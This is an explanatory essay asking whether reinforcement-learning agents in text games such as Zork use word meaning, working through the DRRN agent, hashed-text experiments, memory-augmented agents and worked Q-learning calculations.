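# Do reinforcement learning agents use the meaning of language as humans do? Evidence from text games

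## Text games, reward learning, and what it means to use meaning

A text game, also known as interactive fiction, is a computer program that simulates a world and describes it in writing. Each time the player types a command, the program updates the world and prints a new description. The genre began with *Colossal Cave Adventure* in 1976. It reached a wide public through *Zork*, which four programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in 1977 and the company Infocom later sold in three parts. For about the past decade, artificial intelligence researchers have used text games to train and test agents, which are programs that choose actions to reach a goal. Many of these agents use reinforcement learning, which means they play the same game repeatedly and adjust their choices to score more points.

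In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) replaced every text in text games with a meaningless code, and a standard agent scored about as well as before. This result casts doubt on the seemingly reasonable assumption that a good player must understand language because the games are played entirely through it. Researchers disagree about what the result implies, partly because "understanding language" can mean several things.

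### What the player sees and what the game hides

*Zork I*, the first of the three parts, opens with the words "You are standing in an open field west of a white house". There is a small mailbox nearby. Typing "open mailbox" reveals a leaflet, and if the player then types "take leaflet", the program prints "Taken". Researchers call the text returned after a command the observation. Some commands also raise the score. Climbing into the kitchen through a back window adds 10 points, going down through a trap door in the living room adds 25, and the maximum score is 350. The aim, which does not appear in the opening text, is to gather nineteen treasures and store them in a trophy case.

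The program that runs a text game keeps a complete record of the game's world, including where each object is and whether each door is open. This record is the state of the game, and the player never sees it directly. The game is partially observable when the current observation does not reveal the whole state. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a locked blue chest. The player needs to know whether a blue key turned up earlier, but the room's description doesn't include that. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a more dangerous case in *Zork I*. The living room can look exactly the same before and after the player has solved the puzzle of the dark place below, but whether it is wise to go down depends on whether the player has solved it.

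The standard formal description of such a game is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the command, and on nothing earlier. In the notation of Côté and colleagues, slightly simplified, the process has seven parts, (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, that is, every arrangement the game world can be in.
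- A is the set of actions, here typed commands.
- T gives the probability that a command turns one state into another.
- Ω is the set of observations, the texts a player might see.
- O gives the probability of each observation, given the state and the last command.
- R gives the reward for a command in a state, usually the points gained.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

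The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the current command, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, ten points three commands away count for 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3 points now.

This definition doesn't require the observations to be sentences, and it would also fit a maze whose rooms are marked only with serial numbers. According to Yao and colleagues, text games differ because their texts should serve as clues to T and R as well as labels. For example, a player who reads that they are standing on a cliff can guess what "jump" will do without trying it.

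### Human-written and generated games

Two collections supply most of the games in this literature. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, Jericho, a software package that connects learning agents to games people wrote for other people to enjoy. It covers Infocom titles such as *Zork* and later amateur games, in genres from comedy to horror. The agent's reward is the points it earns in the game.

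TextWorld, by contrast, builds games automatically. It represents a state as a list of logical facts, such as that the apple is in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen, together with rules for changing them. One rule lets the player open a closed container if both are in the same room. To make a quest, the software can work backwards from the goal. For example, it puts an apple in the player's hands, then creates a fridge, moves the apple inside and closes the door. A grammar turns the resulting facts into English. Because the facts are separate from the wording, the same game can appear in different words. Côté and colleagues show a game with a chilled sandwich on the floor and a second version, with identical rules, in which the sandwich is called "adj6 snack6".

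TextWorld games are much easier than Jericho games. Human players often find the solution to a TextWorld game obvious, according to *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022), whereas the Jericho games were meant to challenge them. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in language models. With a limit of 100 commands per game, the best average score was 100% on TextWorld and 13.4% on Jericho. By then the purpose of the games had also shifted. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used 25 Infocom games mainly to test reasoning over a long history of play. It replaced the built-in points with its own checkpoints, on the ground that points often reward exploration more than progress through the story. An agent's score may therefore not show how well it understands a game.

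### Why the games looked like tests of understanding

Researchers originally used text games in reinforcement learning to study language. In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015) argued that because the state is hidden, the player has to understand the text to act. They built a small house game with misleading instructions so that the player would have to do this. One instruction reads "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now", and the right response is to find the apple and eat it, not to take a nap. Hausknecht and colleagues added an argument from common sense. A person who finds a locked chest looks for a key and expects something useful inside, while an untrained agent has no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it.

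Both arguments are convincing for a player who is new to a game. They are weaker for an agent that replays one game for 1.6 million commands, as the main agent in the Jericho experiments did, because it has enough attempts to try even senseless actions such as eating the chest.

Even so, an agent typing at random would not get far. A vocabulary of 700 words yields about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Jericho therefore offers a valid-action list. To compile it, the software saves the game and fills in command patterns such as "put … in …" with objects at hand. It tries each command, restoring the saved game after each trial, and keeps those that change the game world. The list typically contains 10 to 100 commands, according to a Microsoft Research blog post on the work of Yao and colleagues.

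Researchers call this list a handicap, in the sporting sense of an allowance to a weaker player. The allowance is generous. In one case from the same post, the list contains "take off watch" although the observation has not mentioned a watch. The list also removes what Atkinson, Baier and colleagues (2018), in *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition*, regard as the distinctive challenge of the genre. They cite a puzzle by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in which a monkey must work out how to reach some bananas. McCarthy distinguished between whether a workable series of actions exists and whether the monkey can find out that those actions are possible. An agent with a valid-action list is told which actions are possible and only has to choose among them.

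### How DRRN chooses and learns

Yao and colleagues tested an agent called the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN). *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for games that offer the player a menu of choices, and *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) still uses it as a baseline for language-model agents.

DRRN begins with two encoders, networks that turn text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. One of them, fₒ, encodes the observation, and the other, fₐ, encodes each command on the valid-action list. Descriptions tend to be long and commands short, which is the reason for keeping the encoders separate. In the Jericho version both are gated recurrent units, a type of network that reads a text piece by piece and carries a running summary forward. The observation also includes a description of the location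 and a list of what the player is carrying. A third network, g, takes the two vectors and produces a single number:

Q(o, a) = g(fₒ(o), fₐ(a))

This Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it gives command a after observation o. DRRN computes one for every command on the list and then picks a command at random, with better odds for higher values. The rule is known as softmax:

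π(a | o) = exp Q(o, a) / Σ exp Q(o, a′)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of choosing a, and the sum runs over all commands a′ on the list. Hausknecht and colleagues printed a transcript of a trained DRRN playing *Zork I*, with its Q-values. On the first turn, these are 15.78 for "open mailbox", 13.64 for "west", 12.94 for "north" and 12.68 for "south". The formula converts them to a probability of about 82% for "open mailbox" and about 10% for "west". The agent keeps exploring because it sometimes chooses a lower-rated command.

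To learn, the agent stores each turn in a memory as the observation o, the command a, the reward r and the next observation o′. It then draws past turns from the memory and adjusts all three networks so as to shrink the temporal-difference loss:

L = (r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))²

The first two terms inside the brackets are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best command on the next turn. If the earlier estimate Q(o, a) was accurate, it should equal their sum. In the transcript, "open mailbox" earned no reward, and the best command on the following turn had a value of 17.54. If γ is 0.9, the figure He and colleagues used, the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 17.54 = 15.79, almost exactly the 15.78 the agent had predicted. Over many such corrections, the value of a distant reward spreads back to the commands that lead to it.

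| Situation in *Zork I* | Command chosen | Q-value | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| West of the house, mailbox closed | open mailbox | 15.78 | 0 |
| Behind the house, window ajar | open window | 25.55 | 0 |
| Behind the house, window open | west | 28.65 | 10 |
| Living room, trap door open | take all | 28.88 | 0 |
| Living room, carrying lantern and sword | down | 31.94 | 25 |
| Dark cellar | turn on lantern | 7.35 | 0 |
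| Gallery with a beautiful painting | take paintings | 10.64 | 4 |
| Gallery, carrying the painting | put down paintings | 7.71 | 0 |

Much of the agent's play looks sensible. It collects the lantern before going underground and lights it in the dark, but then it picks up a treasure and drops it on the next turn. DRRN averaged 32.6 of the 350 points on *Zork I* and 10.7% of the maximum score across the Jericho games, compared with 1.8% for an agent that picked at random from a dozen stock commands. Because these scores are low, claims that one version of the agent plays as well as another concern the early parts of most games.

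The loss contains no term for what words mean, so the encoders will give "lamp" and "lantern" similar vectors only if that helps to predict points.

### Three questions about meaning

The agent may have dropped the painting because its vectors contain nothing that marks a painting as valuable. Or they may contain this information, but the scoring network doesn't use it or was never trained on the reward for bringing a treasure home. We can't tell which from the transcript, so it helps to separate three questions that discussions of these agents often treat as one.

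One question is whether the agent uses meaning when it chooses an action. Here, an agent uses meaning if it behaves differently because of what words mean, and not only because it can tell one text from another. The natural way to test this is to change the words and observe the agent's behaviour.

Another question is whether the agent's internal representations encode what the text describes. For example, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) considers whether, after a model has processed a short story about a chest, a researcher can recover from its vectors that the chest is empty and has no key in it. Even if the researcher can, the model might not use that information. Harding's criteria for representation, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require both that a network's activity carries information about something and that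 the system uses this information for its task.

An agent could pass tests of whether it uses and encodes meaning within a game without understanding language as a person does. People know about chests, cliffs and darkness from outside the game, and the agent may have no comparable knowledge.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how the answers can differ. They trained DRRN on *Machine of Death*, a story game with a menu of choices, and then had two people reword nearly all the choices. The agent's average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5. In one scene, a crowd looks up in terror and flees. The agent gave "Look up" a value of 16.6 and the reworded "Turn up and look" 17.5, while ignoring the crowd and walking on scored well below zero in both wordings. The researchers concluded that the model was extracting meaning and not simply memorising strings.

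That reading is partly fair as a claim about use, since an agent that had memorised whole strings would have failed. But "Turn up and look" contains both words of "Look up", so some of the success may come from shared words rather than shared meaning. As for encoding, this early DRRN could not capture all of a text's meaning, because it received each text as a bag of words, a tally that discards word order. "The man chases the dog" and "the dog chases the man" were the same input, so its vectors could not record who was chasing whom. As for understanding, eight human players, who could presumably follow every sentence, averaged −5.5 on their first attempts, far below the agent, and 16.0 once they had experience. Scores alone evidently do not show whether a player has human understanding.

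There are four views on these questions. The experiment of Yao and colleagues suggests that an agent trained on reward in a single game needs no word meanings, because it can tell texts apart and remember which commands led to reward. Gu and colleagues hold that meaning matters when there are too many possible situations and commands to memorise. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, hold that a model acquires meaning in pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text, and that later training on game reward can damage that meaning. A more sceptical view is that neither text nor reward gives a model understanding, because neither provides grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about.

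## The view that a reward-trained agent needs no word meanings

The case for this view rests mainly on one set of experiments. To test how far a text-game agent relies on what the texts mean, Yao and colleagues removed the meaning and measured the effect on the score. They used twelve Jericho games, leaving out those in which DRRN could not score at all. For each game they trained a new agent for 100,000 steps, with eight copies of the game running in parallel, and averaged the results of three runs. They recorded a final score, averaged over the last 100 playthroughs of training, and a maximum score, the best from any single playthrough. Every agent had the valid-action list.

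### Two ways of removing meaning

The first altered version, MIN-OB (for "minimising observation"), reduces the observation to the name of the current location. In *Zork I*, a description of a trophy case, an oriental rug and a nailed-up door becomes "Living Room". The commands stay in English. Yao and colleagues wanted to see how much an agent could do with the commands alone, since "unlock box" implies a locked box nearby, and "pick gold" seems worth doing almost anywhere.

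The second version, HASH, replaces every text, including the commands, with a vector of random numbers. A hash function turns the text into an integer, which serves as the seed, or starting point, for the random number generator that produces the vector. The same text always gets the same vector, but changing a single word produces an unrelated one. These vectors replace the outputs of DRRN's two encoders and stay fixed throughout training, so only the scoring network learns.

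In Yao and colleagues' example, the living-room description becomes 0x6fc and "move rug" becomes 0x3a04. The next text, in which the rug slides aside to reveal a trap door, becomes 0x103b, which contains no hint of a trap door. The researchers supposed that people would find such a game unplayable but did not test this.

Ordinary text both identifies a situation and describes it, and the two versions separate these functions. A MIN-OB agent still receives words, but it cannot always tell situations apart, since the living room's name stays the same when someone moves the rug. A HASH agent receives no words, but it can distinguish every pair of texts that an ordinary DRRN can.

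### One update, with and without similar vectors

Hashing also changes what an agent learns from each turn. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, give a formula for this. Suppose that an agent computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector φ, which represents an observation and a command. Correcting the value of one pair (o, a) then changes the value of another pair (ō, ā) by

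ΔQ(ō, ā) = α × δ × [φ(ō, ā) · φ(o, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. The error δ is r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a), the quantity that the temporal-difference loss squares. The term in square brackets is a dot product, which measures how similar the two vectors are. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The formula also holds approximately for a neural network such as DRRN if φ is replaced by the gradient of the Q-value, which measures how the Q-value changes with each weight.

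In this example, two descriptions of the *Zork I* living room with the trap door open are identical except that one ends "You are carrying a lantern" and the other "You are carrying a sword". The command is "down" in both cases. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the agent keeps separate weights for each command, so φ depends only on the observation. Both Q-values start at 10, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

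The agent goes down with the lantern and earns 25 points. The best command on the next turn has a value of 5. The error is therefore

δ = 25 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = 19.5

The value of going down with the lantern rises by 0.1 × 19.5 × 1 = 1.95, to 11.95. An encoder that reads the words will probably give the two texts similar vectors, with a dot product of, say, 0.95. The value of going down with the sword then rises by 0.1 × 19.5 × 0.95 = 1.85, to 11.85, although the agent has never tried it. With hashing, the dot product is about 0, so the value of going down with the sword stays at 10.

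Now suppose the agent tries the sword and dies in the dark, an outcome worth −10. With similar vectors, the error is −10 − 11.85 = −21.85. The correction lowers the value for the sword by 2.19 and the value for the lantern by 2.08.

| | Lantern, similar vectors | Sword, similar vectors | Lantern, hashed | Sword, hashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| After going down with the lantern | 11.95 | 11.85 | 11.95 | 10.00 |
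| After dying with only the sword | 9.87 | 9.67 | 11.95 | 8.00 |

The agent with similar vectors now rates going down with the lantern lower than it did at the start, even though that went well. The hashed agent has kept what it learned from both attempts. Gu and colleagues use almost the same case to explain why ignoring the similarity of texts can help. Adding a lantern to the player's belongings barely changes the text, but it determines whether the player explores the underground or dies there. In other cases, it is useful for value to spread between similar texts. If the texts differed only by a leaflet, which makes no difference underground, the agent with similar vectors would have learned about both situations from one attempt, while the hashed agent would have to learn the same thing twice.

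The real agents differ less than those in the example. HASH gives "down" the same code in both situations and encodes the location and the player's belongings separately from the rest of the observation, so some of the value learned in one situation still carries over to the other. DRRN's encoder also learns during training and can gradually separate the representations of the lantern text and the sword text, whereas HASH's are separate from the first turn.

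Achiam and colleagues concluded that Q-learning tends to be less stable when updating the value of one situation strongly changes the values of others, because a mistake about one situation then spreads to many, and later updates build on it. They analyzed a simplified version of the algorithm and tested their ideas on simulated control tasks, not on text. Still, their conclusion fits Yao and colleagues' hypothesis about their own results, that fixed vectors might make Q-learning easier. While an encoder is still learning, the vector for a given text keeps changing as the scoring network learns to use it, a difficulty that Gruppi and colleagues also describe.

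### What the agents scored

To compare games with different scales, Yao and colleagues divided each score by the game's maximum. Final scores averaged 0.21 of the maximum for DRRN, 0.25 for HASH and 0.12 for MIN-OB. A version of DRRN that also learned to guess the command linking two observations averaged 0.23. The last column of the table below gives HASH's lead over DRRN as a percentage of each game's maximum.

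| Game | Maximum | DRRN | MIN-OB | HASH | HASH's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Balances* | 51 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| *Deephome* | 300 | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | +0.3 |
| *Detective* | 360 | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 0 |
| *Dragon* | 25 | −5.0 | −5.4 | −5.0 | 0 |
| *Enchanter* | 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| *Inhumane* | 90 | 21.1 | 12.4 | 21.9 | +0.9 |
| *Library* | 30 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 17 | +4.3 |
| *Ludicorp* | 150 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | +1.4 |
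| *Omniquest* | 50 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| *Pentari* | 70 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | +36.3 |
| *Zork I* | 350 | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | −1.1 |
| *Zork III* | 7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

HASH did worse than DRRN only on *Zork I*, tied on six games and did better on five. However, most of its lead in average score comes from *Pentari*, where it scored 51.9 out of 70 and DRRN scored 26.5. That gap is 0.363 of the maximum score. Averaged over twelve games, it adds about 0.030 to HASH's lead, which is about 0.035 in total before rounding. Over the other eleven games, DRRN averages 0.196 and HASH 0.201, which is practically a tie.

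The smaller gaps are weak evidence. Each result is an average of three runs, and Yao and colleagues don't report how much the runs for each game varied. The DRRN scores that Hausknecht and colleagues published two years earlier provide a rough check. On *Library*, their DRRN scored 17, the same as HASH. On *Ludicorp*, it scored 13.8, but the agents' scores on that game are so close that an agent choosing at random from a few stock commands scored 13.2, more than Yao and colleagues' DRRN. Even HASH's one loss looks doubtful, because the earlier DRRN scored 32.6 on *Zork I*, below HASH's 35.5. The two teams trained their agents somewhat differently, and on a few games this mattered far more than hashing did. On *Deephome*, for example, DRRN scored 1 for Hausknecht and colleagues and 57 for Yao and colleagues.

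The gap on *Pentari* may well be real. DRRN scored 27.2 there in the earlier experiments, so its 26.5 was probably not bad luck. Gu and colleagues list two agents with more elaborate language processing that averaged 44.4 and 48.2 on this game, which suggests that DRRN is unusually weak at it. But one game out of twelve is weak evidence that agents generally do better without meaning. The evidence that they do about as well is much stronger. Microsoft Research made the more cautious claim in its own account of the work, calling the scores "comparable" and counting three games in which HASH did better.

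Some of the ties also occur because both agents get stuck early. On *Enchanter*, both end with 20 points out of 400, and on *Balances*, neither averages more than 10 out of 51. They may have collected the same easy points and stopped at the same obstacle. *Detective* is more informative because learning agents can finish it. The hashed agent scored 290 out of 360 on that game, the same as the agent given unhashed text.

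MIN-OB never beat DRRN, tying on three games and doing worse on nine. It found good sequences of commands but couldn't repeat them reliably. Its maximum scores averaged 35% of the available points, close to DRRN's 38%. On *Detective* it once reached 350 points, more than either of the other agents, yet its average at the end of training was 86.3. A likely reason is that it has only one Q-value for a command such as "take all" in "Living Room". The command may be useful on one visit and useless on the next, so the agent can only learn some average of the two.

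The results suggest that DRRN's score depends on telling situations apart. MIN-OB, which kept the English commands but reduced each observation to a place name, scored about half as much as the unmodified agent. HASH scored the same as the unmodified agent, even though it kept only the detail and none of the English. Cutting the observation to a place name removes meaning as well as detail, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. But if the loss of meaning were what hurt MIN-OB, HASH should have scored lower too.

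### Two checks on the result

A game whose chance events are the same each time might favour memorising. Some of the games contain chance events, such as the thief who turns up at random in *Zork I*, and Yao and colleagues fixed the random seed in their main experiments so that these events didn't vary. They then reran each game with a seed that changed between playthroughs. DRRN and HASH both averaged about 17% of the maximum score in these runs. Most of the drop from the fixed-seed scores came from *Dragon*, *Zork I* and *Zork III*.

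HASH therefore still matched DRRN but lost its lead, falling from 25% to 17% while DRRN fell from 21% to 17%. HASH's larger fall may be noise, since there was only one run per game. It is also what we would expect if hashed agents cope less well with texts they haven't seen, because some of the randomness is in how the game words its messages. Changing the seed is a mild test, since the map, the puzzles and most of the text stay the same. An agent that has memorised the game can still recognise nearly everything it reads.

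Gruppi and colleagues, a different research group, tested this view on different games. They trained agents to tidy a house by putting objects where they belong, and compared a hashing encoder with one that starts from pretrained word vectors, in which words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. In medium-difficulty games that used vocabulary from training, both agents averaged 0.58 of the maximum score over five runs. The tie is notable because knowing that milk goes in the fridge should help in a tidying game. Two larger pretrained language models, whose weights the researchers kept fixed, did better, at 0.66 and 0.70. So ignoring word meanings can lower an agent's score, even when the words are familiar.

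### Why reward alone does not require meaning

A general reason to expect such results is that giving each distinct text in any text game its own code changes only the names of the items in A and Ω. The hidden states S, the effects of commands T, the rewards R and the discount factor γ stay the same. Every strategy for the original game therefore has a counterpart in the coded game that earns the same score. The best possible score is the same in both games, so reward alone can never make meaning necessary. Meaning can only help an agent find a good strategy sooner or cope with texts it has not met before.

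How much that help matters depends on how much the agent has to memorise. The published solution to *Pentari* is 34 commands long. With 10 to 100 valid commands at each point, an agent that stayed on this path would need between 340 and 3,400 Q-values. The agent will also leave the path and need more Q-values, but it has 100,000 steps of practice to learn them. Under these conditions, a table of codes and values is a workable way to play.

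The strongest version of this view that the evidence supports is that an agent playing a single repeated game is rewarded for telling situations apart, and that using meaning is only one of several ways to do this. Yao (2024), who was first author on the HASH experiments, describes the agent in the doctoral dissertation *Language Agents* as memorising the game with "language as markers". On this account, the words in a text game identify situations for the agent as door numbers identify rooms in a hotel.

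Reward training may even push an agent away from meaning when it has access to words. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the order in which temporal-difference learning picks up different features of a task. They broke the correct values down into components. Some of these change smoothly from one state to the next in the course of play, and others jump up and down. In their simplest case, the error in component i after training time t shrinks in proportion to

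exp(−t(1 − γλᵢ))

where λᵢ is 1 for a component that is the same in every state and −1 for one that is expected to change sign at every step. With γ = 0.9, the term 1 − γλᵢ is 0.1 for the first and 1.9 for the second. The agent therefore learns the abrupt component 19 times as fast. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network which has to fit abrupt differences early on develops representations in which learning about one state has little effect on others. They found this in experiments too. After temporal-difference training, networks updated their values much as a lookup table would, and on tasks with frequent rewards they generalised less between states than networks with random, untrained weights.

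If training on text games has the same effect, hashing only gives an agent from the start what it would have ended up with after training. But Lyle and colleagues did not test text games, where rewards are often rare. In *Zork I*, a player following the solution gets one about every nine steps. Also, "smooth" in their analysis refers to situations that follow one another in play, which may be worded differently. Their work makes it plausible that reward training weakens any links an encoder forms between related texts, but it does not show that this happened to DRRN.

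### The conditions that make memorising easy

Yao and colleagues argued that the usual experiment, which combines reinforcement learning with a valid-action list, does little to make agents learn what words mean. They did not conclude that language is unimportant in text games.

Part of the problem is that the agent is trained and tested on the same game. It sees a limited amount of text and learns only from rare, mostly predictable rewards. Yao and colleagues warn that such an agent easily overfits to one game's scoring, or even to one stage of the game. When they moved encoders from *Zork I* to its sequel *Zork III*, they found that the HASH agent's encoders had learned nothing that transferred.

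The fixed seed, which Hausknecht and colleagues list among Jericho's handicaps, makes this worse. In a game without chance, the same commands always produce the same results, so a player could win by typing commands from a list without looking at the screen. DRRN and HASH can't quite do this, because they pick their commands partly at random and have to detect when they have strayed, but this only requires them to recognise a text.

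The valid-action list also reduces the number of commands the agent must consider. In *Pentari*, filling Jericho's command patterns with every word in the game's vocabulary yields about 32 million commands. Over 34 steps, the agent would need more than a billion Q-values, far too many to learn by trying each one. With the list, it needs at most a few thousand. Microsoft Research argued that the standard objective encourages understanding only as far as the agent needs it to pick the most rewarding command from a list.

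These criticisms limit how far the view extends. An agent that had to write its own commands, or that was trained on some games and tested on others, couldn't rely on a table of familiar codes in the same way. Yao and colleagues recommended both changes but did not test whether either would lead agents to use meaning. In the dissertation, Yao argued more broadly that reinforcement learning can succeed in small, closed and artificial environments without open-ended reasoning in language, so methods developed in them often transfer badly to practical tasks. Yao therefore turned to agents that work on websites and computer code.

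### Not needing meaning and not using it

The experiments show that an agent can match DRRN's score without meaning, but they don't show that DRRN itself ignores meaning. HASH is a separate agent that received only codes from its first turn, not a DRRN that learned to play from English and then lost it. DRRN, trained on real text, might reach the same score in a different way.

Research on language models offers a close parallel. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Models could often answer correctly from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote it had unintentionally left clues. Many researchers took this to mean that models trained on both sentences were probably ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input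 baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On one standard dataset, a model that saw only part of the input was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that saw all of it.

The second figure alone doesn't show how the full model reached its answers, so Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote 600 examples. They kept the sentence that contained the clues but edited its context so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, which made the hypothesis false, but the new premise had the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which made it true. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and get the new example wrong.

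The full model changed its answer correctly between 75% and 90% of the time on seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time on the eighth, in which a hypothesis that the premise had left open became true. A simple model based on words and short phrases got 16% and 24% on the two halves of the test. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong score from part of the input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, but doesn't show that it is doing so.

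The same reasoning applies to HASH. To find out whether DRRN itself uses meaning, a researcher would have to train it on ordinary text and then change the words. The rewording experiment by He and colleagues came close, but it used an earlier version of DRRN and a different kind of game, so the result may not carry over to Jericho.

The result for language inference may not hold for other tasks. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended Srikanth and Rudinger's approach to more tasks and datasets, and found that models trained on full inputs do sometimes rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and dataset. An agent might likewise use the meaning of its texts in one game and treat them as markers in another.

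## The view that meaning matters once memorising fails

An agent can get through a text game by memorising only if it meets the same situations often enough to learn a value for each. Starting from this limit, Gu and colleagues argued that a text game poses several difficulties at once, and that meaningless codes help with only some of them. Codes work well for marking which situation the agent is in, including facts that the current text leaves out. They work poorly when there are too many situations and commands to learn one by one, because they don't show which situations are alike. Yao was a joint first author of this paper too, and its argument refines the HASH result more than it opposes it.

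### Remembering what the current text leaves out

Gu and colleagues illustrate the value of history with the lantern in *Zork I*. Suppose the player has left it in the kitchen and now stands in the living room beside the open trap door. Going down without a light is likely to be fatal, so the player should fetch the lantern first. But the living-room text doesn't mention the kitchen's contents, and the list of belongings shows only that the player doesn't have the lantern. An ordinary DRRN receives the same input whichever other room the lantern is in, so its Q-value for "east", the way back to the kitchen, can't depend on whether the lantern is there.

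The agent needs to record enough of the past to tell different situations apart. But if it records too much, such as every text since the start of the game, a situation gets a new code each time the player reaches it by a different route, and the agent hardly ever sees a familiar code.

Gu and colleagues' agent, DRRN-LoG (for "location graph"), records two things. To identify the current place, it notes the names of the neighbouring places, which the software finds by trying each direction and then restoring the saved game. This separates rooms that share a name. It also keeps the last description the player saw of every place, which in the example would include the lantern in the kitchen. The agent hashes each record and adds the two resulting vectors to the output of DRRN's usual text encoders:

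situation = [f₁(response), f₂(belongings), f₃(place), H(neighbouring places), H(last description of every place)]

Each f is a trained encoder that reads words, and H is the hash function.

On *Zork I*, information about its current location apparently helped the agent more than a record of where it had left things, which the lantern example illustrates. The score fell much further when the researchers removed the code for the current place than when they removed the stored descriptions. An agent that received the true identity of each room instead of the approximation did as well on average as DRRN-LoG. In a playthrough that Gu and colleagues printed, the agent enters a maze whose rooms nearly all have the same description and finds a bag of coins there worth 10 points.

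### Scores with and without text encoders

The researchers tested DRRN-LoG on six Jericho games, which they chose because two agents with more elaborate language processing had done well on them. *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of these agents, MPRC-DQN, which treats play as a reading test. The question is a verb pattern such as "break … with …", and the agent fills the gaps with objects it finds in the current observation and in up to two earlier ones that mention an object now present. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) introduced the other, KG-A2C, which builds a knowledge graph, a growing list of facts such as which object is in which room. The agent uses the graph as a memory and as a source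 of objects for its commands.

As a share of the maximum score, DRRN averaged 0.28, KG-A2C 0.27, DRRN-LoG 0.36 and MPRC-DQN 0.41. Most of MPRC-DQN's lead over DRRN-LoG comes from *Zork III*. Over the other five games, MPRC-DQN averages 0.41 and DRRN-LoG 0.40. Better memory doesn't explain much of MPRC-DQN's success on *Zork III*, because in Guo and colleagues' experiments a version that ignored past observations still scored 2.83 there, compared with 3.63 for the full agent. DRRN-LoG's improvement over DRRN also has more than one source. Its encoders matched words in the observation to words in the command, and they were trained to predict which command linked two observations. The prediction task alone had raised DRRN's average to 0.30.

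Gu and colleagues then removed every text encoder, including the one for commands, so that only the hash codes described the situation. The average fell from 0.36 to 0.21. To check whether the approximate hash codes caused the drop, they replaced them with a true state code, which Jericho computes from the game's complete record. This agent averaged 0.37 with text encoders and 0.22 without them, although it could still identify every situation.

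| Game | HASH | DRRN-LoG | MPRC-DQN | DRRN-LoG without encoders | True state code without encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 35.5 | 51.2 | 38.3 | 4.13 | 6.25 |
| *Zork III* | 0.4 | 1.33 | 3.0 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| *Pentari* | 51.9 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 20.3 | 20 |
| *Detective* | 290 | 288.8 | 317.7 | 281.3 | 280 |
| *Ludicorp* | 14.8 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 10.15 | 9.5 |
| *Inhumane* | 21.9 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
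| Average share of maximum | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The drop looks smaller when *Detective* is included. DRRN-LoG lost only 7.5 points on that game, but its average over the other five fell from 0.27 to 0.10. *Detective* is probably easy to memorise. According to Guo and colleagues, a player gets a reward every two steps on average, so the agent has little to remember between rewards.

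### Why three codes work better than one

HASH had no text encoders either, yet it averaged 0.34 on the same games, compared with 0.22 for the agent with the true state code. Neither agent had access to the meaning of any word, so the gap must have another cause. Gu and colleagues attribute it to HASH's separate codes for the response, the belongings and the place, which let similar situations share part of their representation. A single code for the whole state changes completely if anything in the game changes, even if a window only goes from ajar to open.

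Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts describe the whole state of a game. They can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so an agent with one code per state has 1,024 values to learn for each command. If the agent instead receives three codes, covering three, three and four of the facts, there are only 2³ + 2³ + 2⁴ = 32 possible codes. It then has 32 numbers to learn for each command, provided that the command's value is roughly the sum of a contribution from each code. An eleventh fact would double the 1,024 values to 2,048 but might raise the 32 only to 40.

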